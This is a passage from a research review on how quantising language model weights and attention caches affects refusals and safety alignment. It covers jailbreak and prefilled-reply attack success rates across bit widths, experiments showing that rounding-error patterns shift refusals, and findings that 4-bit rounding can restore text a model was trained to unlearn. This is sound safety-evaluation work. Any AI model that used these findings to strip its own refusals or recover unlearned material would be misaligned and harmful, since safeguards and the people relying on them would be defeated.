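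The size of the rounding error makes it plausible that 8-bit and good 4-bit copies stay aligned. With simple rounding, the largest weight in a block is 127 steps from zero at 8 bits, 7 at 4 bits, 3 at 3 bits and 1 at 2 bits. Compared with 4 bits, the error variance is therefore about 1/330 as large at 8 bits, about 5 times as large at 3 bits and 49 times as large at 2 bits. If a model strongly favours refusing a request, that refusal could survive 8-bit rounding and perhaps 4-bit rounding, but far fewer decisions would survive at 2 bits. Methods designed for 2 bits round less crudely, so they do less damage than simple rounding.

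### An early statement of the view

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) first made this case in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three models with 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, its preference-tuned version Llama 2 Chat, and Vicuna, another chat model. They scored each copy from 0 to 100 on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Five were stereotyping, privacy, toxicity, fairness and ethics. The other three were robustness to text altered by an adversary, to unfamiliar kinds of text and to misleading examples in the prompt.

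The 8-bit test compared an AWQ and a GPTQ copy of each model with the original, making 48 comparisons in all. In 47 of them the score moved by less than 3 points, and no score fell by more than 2. The exception was the GPTQ copy of Vicuna, whose toxicity score improved by 20 points. The base Llama 2 had no alignment training, yet its copies stayed as close to the original as those of Llama 2 Chat. Hong and colleagues concluded that alignment does not explain why 8-bit copies are faithful. Because a copy also keeps the original's poor behaviour, they advise developers to start from a trustworthy model.

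Hong and colleagues quantised Llama 2 Chat to 4 bits three times, each with a different random sample of calibration text. No dimension fell by more than 5 points on average, but ethics rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and to 76.3 with GPTQ. Much of the gain came from prompts that add an excuse to an immoral act, where the 4-bit copy more often classed the act as immoral despite the excuse. They regard this as an almost free improvement, but the 22-point change with GPTQ counts against the claim that 4-bit copies behave like the models they came from. The choice of calibration text alone could move the GPTQ copy's scores for fairness, ethics and misleading examples by more than 5 points.

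The gain in ethics disappeared at 3 bits. AWQ's largest loss was about 10 points, on fairness, but GPTQ lost about 30 points on unfamiliar text and 50 on toxicity. GPTQ's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only about 8. The GPTQ copy responded to about 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% for versions with more bits, despite instructions to avoid toxic content. Hong and colleagues suspect that it had lost some of its general ability to follow instructions.

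### Eight bits in later studies

Later work has mostly confirmed the 8-bit result on newer and smaller models. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) tested refusals after making random changes to harmful prompts, such as deleting characters or adding a random suffix. Models with 8-bit weights and activations stayed as safe as their originals. Copies with 4-bit weights tended to be less safe, and Llama 3's safety dropped by 10.5%. Quantisation mattered less than model size or extra safety training. Qwen 2's safety dropped by an average of 23.2% when its size went from 1.5 to 0.5 billion parameters. Kaya's 8-bit copies of three small chat models also showed no significant change in their rates of harmful replies.

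Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested GPTQ copies of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised for medicine. At 8 bits, the largest loss on three multiple-choice tests was 1.9% of the original score. They describe 8-bit GPTQ as safe for every model and benchmark, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical emergencies fell by 9.4%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the test had only 19 such conversations and each model graded its own answers.

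The 8-bit result concerns weights, and most of these studies compressed nothing else. A service that also compresses the attention cache faces a separate risk. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's success rate at following precise instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8% with a 6-bit cache. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, unlike the smaller Mistral-7B. With a 2-bit cache, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 98.4% of its refusals.

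### Human ratings at 4 and 2 bits

Kaya cites an audit by Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), as do Twagirayezu and Mitra. The audit used human raters as well as an AI judge. Kharinaev's team took an existing set of safety prompts and asked GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly it would deflect each one instead of answering directly. They dropped prompts rated below 50 and checked the rest by hand, which left 1,067 difficult prompts.

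Five human assessors labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or erroneous. The majority label was used, and ties went to the more cautious label. The assessors judged 90.59% of the 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B's answers safe, compared with 90.75% for a 4-bit copy made with QUIK and 78.81% for a 2-bit copy made with QUIP#. The 16-bit and 4-bit results differ by about two answers. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 2.5 points on that difference, so a large loss at 4 bits is unlikely. At 2 bits, the share of answers not judged safe more than doubled, from 9.4% to 21.2%, though some of those answers may have been garbled rather than harmful.

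QUIK, a good example of careful 4-bit quantisation, builds on GPTQ but keeps the most important weights at 16 bits. QUIP# multiplies each weight matrix by other matrices that spread out its extreme values, then reverses the effect when the model runs. The audit's other methods were AWQ and AQLM. AQLM replaces short runs of weights with entries from a learned table and is meant for very low precision.

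QUIK's success did not carry over to another model. An AI judge, which matched the human label on 92% of the answers on which the assessors agreed, scored the remaining copies. On Llama at 4 bits, QUIK was the safest method and AWQ had a notable drop. On Mistral-7B, AWQ was the best and QUIK lost a good deal of safety. The same audit also measured accuracy on questions that the model had to answer from supplied documents:

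| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 68.4% | 71.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 65.5% | 51.9% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 61.7% | 68.6% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 65.3% | 67.9% |

An accuracy test would have exposed the bad QUIK copy of Mistral, which lost 20 points. But it would have misled anyone choosing a 4-bit copy of Llama for safety, because AWQ was the most accurate and QUIK the least. The human result for QUIK therefore comes from a favourable pairing of method and model. It shows that a 4-bit copy can stay as safe as its original, but not that 4-bit copies usually do.

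On multiple-choice safety questions, the 4-bit copies scored higher than the originals on average, but this is weak evidence of alignment because the same questions did not distinguish the normal Llama from an "abliterated" version, modified to remove its refusals. The open-ended prompts clearly separated the two.

The audit's newer version is less reassuring than its earlier one. The earlier version covered 24 settings on two models and found minimal loss of safety at 4 bits, with large differences between methods. The newer one covers 66 quantised variants of four models and adds two methods of quantisation-aware training, in which a model trains with its weights already rounded. It finds that quantisation can weaken safety with or without training, that the training-based methods, including QLoRA, weaken it more, and that no method is consistently the safest.

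### Precision and temperature together

Safety tests often run a model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. Many services use a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to appear. A quantised copy might be safe at zero but unsafe at a higher temperature. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested this with nine instruction-tuned models from six families. They ran each model at 16 bits, as an 8-bit GPTQ copy and as a 4-bit AWQ copy, at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They report results for 161 of the 162 combinations, with about 2,000 replies each. A panel of six AI models judged the replies.

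At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. Clear harm was concentrated in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model at 16 bits, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The count is better evidence that 4-bit AWQ does no general harm than that it helps. If quantisation had no effect and each rate moved up or down by chance, at least seven models would avoid a rise about 9% of the time.

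Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantisation and a higher temperature do more harm in combination than the sum of their separate harms. Suppose quantisation alone adds 4 points to the attack success rate and a higher temperature alone adds 3. A combined rise above 7 would mean that each makes the other's effect worse. Their index of this effect ran from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the combination usually did less harm than the sum. A developer who has measured each change separately therefore has some reason to expect that combining them will do no more harm than the two measured harms added together.

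At a temperature of 1, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. This instability matters because a user can repeat a refused request. If a model fulfils a particular request one time in five, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. As a rule of thumb, Prasad and Pal suggest that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but that safety claims at higher temperatures should include how stable the answers are over repeated samples.

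They consider sampling a larger risk than quantisation, whereas *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* ranks quantisation higher. The prompts may explain the difference. In that study, a higher temperature made unaltered harmful prompts more successful, but combining it with random changes to the prompts tended to make the attack less effective, possibly because the changes had already supplied the randomness.

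The factorial design used GPTQ only at 8 bits and AWQ for all its 4-bit copies, so it had no copies in 4-bit GPTQ, the format with the largest loss in Kadadekar's audit. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested that format on 450 harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate was 17.8% lower, in relative terms, than at 16 bits, although it lost less than 2% of its score on each multiple-choice test. No model in the study refused more than 74.9% of the requests at 16 bits, so the drop was at most about 13 percentage points. Twagirayezu and Mitra counted refusals by keyword, which can exaggerate such losses.

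### Which models count as strongly aligned?

The rule of thumb is true by definition if "strongly aligned" means only that a model kept its refusals after quantisation. Prasad and Pal avoid the plainest form of this circularity, because SmolLM3-3B's attack success rate at 16 bits already shows that it is weak. Picking out the worst scorer probably doesn't explain its decline either. A model that comes last partly through bad luck should tend to do better on the next test, but SmolLM3-3B did much worse.

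Still, one model is weak evidence for a general rule. SmolLM3-3B's odds of fulfilling a harmful request rose about 2.5 times, but that could be due to its small size or its model family. Strong models can also look resistant to quantisation simply because their attack success rates start near zero. The same increase in odds would raise a 2% attack success rate to 4.8%. Most people would call that model robust because its rate rose by only about 3 points, yet it would give more than twice as many harmful replies.

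Relative figures can mislead in the opposite way. In Twagirayezu and Mitra's study, Meditron-7B refused about 46 of the 450 requests at 16 bits, the lowest rate of any model tested, and about 33 at 4 bits. That 28.3% relative drop seems to confirm that weak alignment is fragile, but Meditron is not tuned to follow instructions, so it had little alignment to lose.

A high refusal rate at 16 bits does not guarantee a safe copy either, as the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B in Kadadekar's audit showed. If rounding caused that copy to refuse less often, the original's refusal rate is a poor measure of strong alignment. If the software or the prompt format caused it, the rule could still be right. In a fair test, researchers would set the cut-off in advance, for instance an attack success rate below 5% at 16 bits on one set of prompts, then quantise models on either side of it and compare them on a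 different set.

Likewise, a developer can't tell from the quantisation method and number of bits alone whether a 4-bit copy will be good. QUIK produced a good 4-bit copy of Llama but not of Mistral.

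## The case that each quantised copy must be judged separately

QUIK's mixed record fits a third view, that the effect of quantisation on refusals depends on the particular rounding errors in each copy. Rounding a model's 3 billion weights creates 3 billion small errors, and two 4-bit methods create different sets of them. One set might make the model refuse more often and the other less often. If so, a developer can't predict the change in refusals from the number of bits or how much general quality the copy has lost.

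In November 2026 Kaya tested this view against a simpler explanation, that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding might make some models more compliant and others less. Audits would then disagree only because they tested different models. Kaya disturbed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns, and checked whether refusals changed in the same way. Gong, Liu and colleagues had made this comparison for general performance, using 8-bit quantisation, in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024). Artificial errors did about as much damage as real quantisation errors in the BLOOM models, but considerably more in the LLaMA models.

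The three chat models in Kaya's study were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters each. Kaya recorded the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

### Label churn and net shifts

Kaya began with 8-bit copies, where a real effect was unlikely. Running the same 16-bit model twice gave identical text. The 8-bit copies predicted text almost as well as their originals, yet only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the original's token for token. The judge's label was different on 3–10% of prompts, while the rate of harmful replies hardly changed.

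The likely cause is greedy decoding (temperature zero). Suppose that early in a reply, a word leading to refusal has a probability of 40.1% and a word leading to compliance has 39.9%. Even the error from 8-bit quantisation can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply then continues from the word leading to compliance. On another prompt, the error can turn compliance into refusal. For the 8-bit Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 of 562 labels changed, roughly 29 towards harm and 25 away from it, for a net change of four prompts.

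Churn is Kaya's name for the flip rate of these labels, and the shift is the change in the overall rate. If only the original's reply is harmful on $b$ prompts, and only the copy's is harmful on $c$ prompts, then for $n$ prompts

$$\text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n}$$

Churn roughly doubled at 4 bits, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%, but sampling alone can change about as many labels. When Kaya sampled replies instead of decoding greedily, the labels from two runs of the same 16-bit model differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

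Other work found that quantising models that choose from fixed options changed many answers but barely affected accuracy. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested two such models from Cloudflare. The Q4_K_M copy of the larger model, which has 27 billion parameters, changed 1,000 of 31,275 answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, a net loss of six correct answers. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, used to judge pairs of responses, changed 6.37% of its decisions while its accuracy rose by 0.07 points.

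To find a net effect among so many changes, Kaya gave each copy the same prompts as its original and tested whether the changed labels split evenly. Every 4-bit result then has an 8-bit result beside it, which serves as a null, a comparison where no effect is expected. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a slightly cautious formula for the smallest shift $\delta$ that a paired test will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level:

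$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\text{churn}}{n}}$$

With 18% churn and 562 prompts, the smallest detectable shift, $\delta$, is 5.0 points. At the same churn, it is 8.0 points for the 220 direct harmful requests and jailbreaks in Kadadekar's audit, and detecting a shift of 2 points would take about 3,500 prompts. A small audit that finds no significant change may therefore have missed a modest one, and Zhuang and colleagues recommend publishing $b$ and $c$ so that readers can check.

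### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya used two settings. In the first, the reply already begins as if the model had agreed to a harmful request, and Kaya tested whether the model continues it. In the second, the model receives jailbreak prompts and writes its reply from the start. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, when the model goes from 16 bits to simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 64.

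| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model begins the reply | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Reply already begun | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only two of the changes, +6.2 and −10.3 percentage points, are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The +6.2 is the rise in Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies, from 18.0% to 24.2%, when the start of the reply was already written. The judge's label changed on 101 prompts, 68 of them towards harm and 33 away from it.

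For the human estimate of 19.4 points, Kaya labelled 800 replies from the three models without knowing which version had written them. In 101 of the Qwen2.5-3B pairs, the judge had found only one reply harmful. Among these, Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the 16-bit reply harmful in 9. This is good evidence that the 4-bit version gives harmful replies more often, but the size of the difference is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. These pairs contribute only 4.4 points to the estimate. Most of the rest seems to come from a random sample of 25 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each of those pairs represents about 16 prompts, so a net difference of about five pairs would account for it.

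On a development set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Kaya found that Llama-3.2-3B's compliance was 14.5 points lower at 4 bits than at 16. Kaya then confirmed the drop on 400 new prompts, where compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Only the 16-bit original complied on 54 of the new prompts, and only the 4-bit copy on 13. The second set proved necessary for Qwen3-4B, whose compliance rose by 10.0 points on the development set but by only 3.8 on the new prompts.

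The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, up from 9.5%), so its drop in compliance doesn't mean that it is better at recognising harm. It refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before. The rise in refusals is only 12 requests out of 210 and comes from an unplanned comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in compliance. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the same jailbreak-style requests fell by 8.6 points.

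Each affected model shifted in only one of the two settings. When Kaya wrote the start of Llama-3.2-3B's replies to the jailbreak prompts, the model's 10.3-point drop shrank to an insignificant 1.3 points. A developer who tested only one setting would have missed one of the two shifts.

### Replacing the rounding errors

To find out what caused the shifts, Kaya built 16-bit models whose weights contained altered versions of the errors from 4-bit quantisation. In the earlier example block of eight weights, 0.12 became 0.10, an error of −0.02, and 0.07 became 0.10, an error of +0.03.

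Adding the real errors to the original weights closely reproduced the 4-bit copy's behaviour, as expected, which rules out the arithmetic that the software uses for 4-bit models as the cause. The mirror image subtracts the errors instead, moving every weight just as far in the opposite direction, so 0.12 becomes 0.14 and 0.07 becomes 0.04. If only the size and location of the errors mattered, the mirror image would shift refusals the same way as the real errors.

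Shuffling reassigns the 64 rounding errors in each group to different weights within that group. If the shift depended only on which errors a group contained, and not on which weight each one fell on, it would remain after shuffling. Gaussian errors are drawn from a normal distribution and scaled so that each row of a weight matrix moves by the same overall amount as under rounding. They keep the size of the disturbance but remove its pattern, so they test whether size alone is enough to cause the shift. Halving and doubling the rounding errors tests whether the shift grows with them.

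| Errors in the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

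The six random versions average +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither differs significantly from zero. Neither model therefore has a strong general tendency to move in the direction its 4-bit copy did. The mirror images reversed the sign of both estimates. Neither reversal is significant by itself, but each mirror image differs clearly from the real copy. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, likewise found that rearranging errors of the same size could strengthen or weaken a model's implanted preference for pandas.

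The evidence for Llama-3.2-3B is less clear. Its three shuffled versions average −4.8 points, nearly half the real copy's −10.3, so part of the drop may not depend on where each error falls. The random versions range from −7.3 to +6.5, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real copy's shift is less than two standard deviations from their mean. Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two cases where the 4-bit copy had shifted, which makes the real errors more likely to look extreme. The experiment shows that noise of this size can move refusals either way, depending on the pattern, but not that rounding does more harm than random noise of the same size.

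### Why likelihood can miss the change

A simple approximation accounts for both the steady growth with error size and the failure of a perplexity check to reveal it. Let $W$ be the original weights, $E$ the rounding errors and $a$ their scale, so that the altered weights are $W + aE$. For small errors,

$$\text{change in refusal rate} \approx a\,(g \cdot E) \qquad\qquad \text{added loss} \approx a^2 k$$

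where $g$ holds the sensitivity of the refusal rate to each weight, and $k$ is a positive number that depends on $E$. Doubling $a$ doubles the change in refusals, and making it negative reverses the change. The loss behaves differently because Kaya measured it on harmless replies written by the original model, which is already close to the best possible predictor of its own text. Errors in either direction make the prediction worse, and when the errors are small the loss is very small.

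Halving the errors should therefore keep half of the shift but only a quarter of the added loss. In Llama-3.2-3B, halving them kept 56% of the shift and 13% of the added loss. The model's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points, while its loss rose by only 0.005 per token, a 0.5% rise in perplexity. No real format produces exactly these half-size errors, but the result shows that a copy can pass a likelihood check even though its refusals have changed.

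The approximation also helps to reconcile this result with *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods' errors on samples of ordinary web text were strongly correlated, at 0.82 on average, so different methods tend to have trouble with the same passages. The error pattern can still matter, because two sets of errors can add similar amounts of loss while pushing refusals in opposite directions. The real errors and their mirror image did this in Qwen2.5-3B, where they added losses of 0.144 and 0.131 per token.

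### Different 4-bit copies of the same model

Real quantisation methods also produce different error patterns. Kaya compared several of these methods on the two models that had shifted. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format. Added loss is the increase in loss per token on the original model's harmless replies. The shifts are for the same settings as in the previous table.

| Copy | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, added loss | Qwen2.5-3B, shift | Llama-3.2-3B, added loss | Llama-3.2-3B, shift |
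|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.50 | 0.000 | +0.7 | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Simple 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Build failed | Excluded | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | Not comparable | −1.2 | Not comparable | +2.5 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, neither bits per weight nor added loss predicts how much a quantised copy's behaviour shifts. MXFP4 uses the fewest bits and adds the most loss, but it caused no significant shift. Simple 4-bit rounding in groups of 32 and Q4_K_M both use 5.00 bits per weight, but the simple rounding raised harmful replies by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M did not raise them.

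Added loss tracks behaviour change better within Llama-3.2-3B. Of the four measured 4-bit copies, AWQ added the least loss and didn't shift significantly, while MXFP4 added the most and shifted furthest. Only simple rounding and GPTQ swap places when the copies are ranked by behaviour change instead of loss. Four copies are too few to establish or rule out a relationship. The case against relying on likelihood rests on Qwen2.5-3B, the half-size errors, and the comparison between models. Simple rounding added about a quarter as much loss to Llama-3.2-3B as to Qwen2.5-3B but changed Llama's behaviour more.

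In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B each fell by more than 20 points. In Kaya's study, the AWQ copy showed no significant shift and the GPTQ copy became less compliant. The two studies used different prompts, software and ways of counting refusals, so the error pattern is only one possible reason for the disagreement. Still, the disagreement shows that knowing the names of the method and the model is not enough to predict even the direction of the change.

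The error pattern cannot easily explain Kadadekar's audit as a whole, because all eleven of its AWQ and GPTQ copies refused less often than their baselines. If each copy were equally likely to refuse more or less often, all eleven would refuse less often in about one audit in 2,000. Copies of the same model are not fully independent, so the true odds are less extreme, but a shared cause is still more likely than coincidence. That cause could be the calibrated methods or the prompt format. A change of software alone looks less likely. Kaya found no significant difference when running the 16-bit models on identical prompts in two programs, and Blagojevich and Sunderland found that changing software at 16 bits altered less than 0.7% of their models' answers.

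### What a developer can still predict

The bias changes that Hua and colleagues found are the broadest support for the view that each copy differs. They went both ways about equally often, as accidental changes would. Twagirayezu and Mitra also argue for auditing each model and task instead of using rules based on the number of bits. Neither study altered the quantisation errors, so only Kaya's experiment tests whether the pattern of those errors causes a change in refusals.

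Kaya also checked whether the models' activations could warn of a change in behaviour, using the direction that earlier work had linked to refusal. The errors from 4-bit quantisation moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations away from refusal and Llama-3.2-3B's slightly towards it, in line with their behaviour. But activations moved nearly as far in some copies whose behaviour had not changed, so the measurement did not distinguish the copies whose behaviour had.

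Xu and colleagues had more success with the attention cache. Their test finds the layer where quantisation flips the most refusals, then compares how many flip when the whole layer shares one scale and when each channel has its own. If separate scales prevent most of the flips, finer quantisation is likely to help. With 20 prompts for this comparison, the test identified the right kind of remedy for all nine main models and for a tenth from another family. It doesn't remove the need for safety testing, because it works by counting the refusals lost when the cache is quantised. Nobody has shown that it works for errors in the weights.

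For a developer with enough memory, 8 bits remains the safest choice among those Kaya tested, since no 8-bit copy shifted significantly after correction. Q4_K_M shifted neither of the two models Kaya tried it on, and Kadadekar also found no large change in that format. It is therefore a reasonable first candidate at 4 bits, but two small studies are not enough to establish that it is safe for an untested model.

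Kaya's results may not extend to larger models or to services that sample their replies, because the main tests used greedy decoding on models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only the setting with the reply already begun. The Llama-3.2-3B result therefore depends on AI judges, although a second judge also found a drop, of 7.2 points. The study tested no copies made with bitsandbytes, the library commonly used for NF4, double quantisation and QLoRA, so it gives no direct evidence about any of them.

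## Does rounding erase what preference tuning changed?

Kaya's experiment dealt with the errors that rounding adds to a model, but rounding might also remove the changes made by preference tuning. Preference tuning moves most weights by much less than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, so a weight often rounds to the same value before and after tuning. If that happened throughout the model, rounding would return it to its state before it learned to refuse.

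### Why small changes usually survive

Rounding can erase most of the individual weight changes from preference tuning and still preserve their average. Suppose a 4-bit format has a step of 0.01 and preference tuning adds 0.0005 to every weight. A weight of 0.0123 becomes 0.0128, and both round to 0.01. A weight of 0.0148 becomes 0.0153, which crosses the rounding boundary at 0.015, so its rounded value changes from 0.01 to 0.02. Because the update is a twentieth of a step, about one weight in twenty crosses a boundary. Among 1,000 weights, about 50 rounded values move by 0.01 and the rest stay the same. The total change is about 0.5, which equals the sum of 1,000 updates of 0.0005.

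A general form of this argument appears in Yuan and Yuan (2026), *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, which takes it from older work on signal processing. If the step is $\Delta$ and the update $u$ is smaller than the step, the change $c$ in the rounded weight satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[c] = u \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(c) = \Delta|u| - u^2$$

In the example, the standard deviation of $c$ is 0.0022, more than four times the update, so the outcome for any one weight is mostly chance. But a layer's output adds up the effects of thousands of weights. If $n$ updates contribute equally and in the same direction, the ratio of surviving signal to noise is about $\sqrt{n|u|/\Delta}$. This ratio is 14 for 4,096 weights and 224 for a million.

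The argument requires that weights lie evenly within their cells, where a cell is the range of weights that round to the same value, and that a weight's position in its cell not depend on its update. Yuan and Yuan assume this rather than derive it from how networks train. The assumption is plausible when an ordinary 16-bit model is rounded to 4 bits, because the 4-bit values played no part in its training. It fails completely if the weights already sit on the values that the format allows. Every weight then starts in the middle of its cell, and rounding erases any update smaller than half a step.

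Even if the average update survives rounding, rounding errors can change the quantised copy's behaviour, as they did in Kaya's experiment. In the example, these errors reach 0.005, ten times the size of the update.

### Forgotten text that came back

Concern about erasure became prominent through research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular knowledge, such as a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Three of the methods use negative preference optimisation (NPO), which adapts DPO by treating the text to forget as a rejected response. The other three reverse ordinary training to make the correct next word less likely.

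Four of the six unlearning methods included a constraint to protect the model's other knowledge. Models trained with these four retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. In one Harry Potter test, unlearning cut a model's score for reciting the text from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 75.6. A 4-bit copy of the model before unlearning scored 85.3, so quantisation had undone most of the unlearning. AWQ and GPTQ gave almost the same results as simple rounding on the news articles, while 8-bit copies stayed close to the unquantised models.

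Zhang and colleagues blame small updates. Unlearning usually uses a low learning rate, the number that scales each weight update, because larger updates damage the rest of the model. The weights therefore end up so close to the original ones that most round to the same 4-bit values. They add that a weight must change by more than a whole rounding step to end up at a different value, which is too strong. In the example above, 0.0148 crossed a boundary after a change of a twentieth of a step. Small updates alone shouldn't bring the text back if their average survives rounding.

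Raising the learning rate helped. When Zhang and colleagues combined a higher rate with training only the parts of the model most relevant to the text, one method's Harry Potter score was 16.6 before rounding and 16.4 after. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits another, in which the damage starts before rounding.

### Weights frozen in bfloat16

Most language models train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow. Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) found that the median weight in a 1.5-billion-parameter model has a magnitude of 0.025 (*Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*). Neighbouring bfloat16 values there are about 0.00012 apart, so an update must reach about 0.00006 to change the stored weight.

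At a learning rate of 0.00001, a typical step of Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves a weight by no more than about 0.00001. If the weight is stored in bfloat16, it then rounds back to its previous value. Trainers normally avoid this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps can accumulate. After seven such steps in the same direction, the master weight has moved by 0.00007 and its bfloat16 version changes. Without a master copy, each step starts from the same stored value, so the weight never moves, however long training lasts.

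In December 2026 Yuan and Yuan reported that five of seven public code repositories for unlearning, including the code behind the original finding, keep no master copy of the weights by default on a single graphics processor. In the trainers for the two most widely used benchmarks, 83–95% of the weights never changed. At the usual learning rate, only weights within about 0.004 of zero could change, because bfloat16 values further from zero are too far apart for an update to register. In one set of runs on Llama-2-7B, 17% of the weights changed, 99% of them in this band.

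Updates confined to such small weights no longer meet the even-spread condition, because a single 4-bit cell can contain all of them. The risk of losing these updates is greatest in formats with wide gaps around zero, such as FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format in the bitsandbytes library. For a block whose largest weight is 0.08, FP4 can represent 0 and ±0.0004, but the next values are ±0.013. If training halves a weight from 0.003 to 0.0015, both versions round to 0.0004. NF4's cell around zero is about half as wide as the range that FP4 rounds to those three values.

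To test whether freezing caused the text to return, Yuan and Yuan used a version of NPO to train Llama-2-7B to forget the news articles, and varied only how each updated weight was written back. The alternative was stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. An update of a twelfth of a gap then moves the weight by a whole gap one time in twelve, so the average change equals the intended update. The table gives each model's score for reciting the articles, averaged over three training runs. A separate set of runs used a 32-bit master copy.

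| How training stored the weights | Weights that moved | Unquantised | FP4 | GPTQ, one scale per channel | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, nearest value | 17% | 0.00 | 30.21 | 19.01 | 1.40 |
| bfloat16, stochastic rounding | 92% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 32-bit master copy | 100% | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

Stochastic rounding cut the rebound in FP4 from 30.2 to 0.09, which is strong evidence that how the trainer stored its weights made the unlearning fragile. The comparison is imperfect because stochastic rounding also made the total update about 2.5 times as large. Yuan and Yuan therefore stopped other runs earlier, when the models still recited a little of the text. In those runs, quantising to FP4 raised the score by 24.9 points with frozen weights, but by only 2.1 with either stochastic rounding or a master copy. The updates still differed in size, by 25% for the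 master copy, so size could explain part of the gap.

To separate the effect of where updates fall from that of bfloat16 itself, Yuan and Yuan trained a 1-billion-parameter model entirely in 32 bits but let only 9% of its weights change. Rounding to FP4 restored 26.2 points of the forgotten material when those were the weights nearest zero, but none when they were large or randomly chosen. The same kind of restriction on the 7-billion-parameter model reproduced only part of the FP4 rebound, so updates to weights near zero do not fully explain it in that model.

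The rebound also depends on the learning rate. In single runs on Llama-2-7B with frozen weights, doubling the rate nearly removed the FP4 rebound, while halving it produced a severe rebound in NF4 as well, with a score of 38.4. So although NF4 did little harm at the standard rate, it is not always safe.

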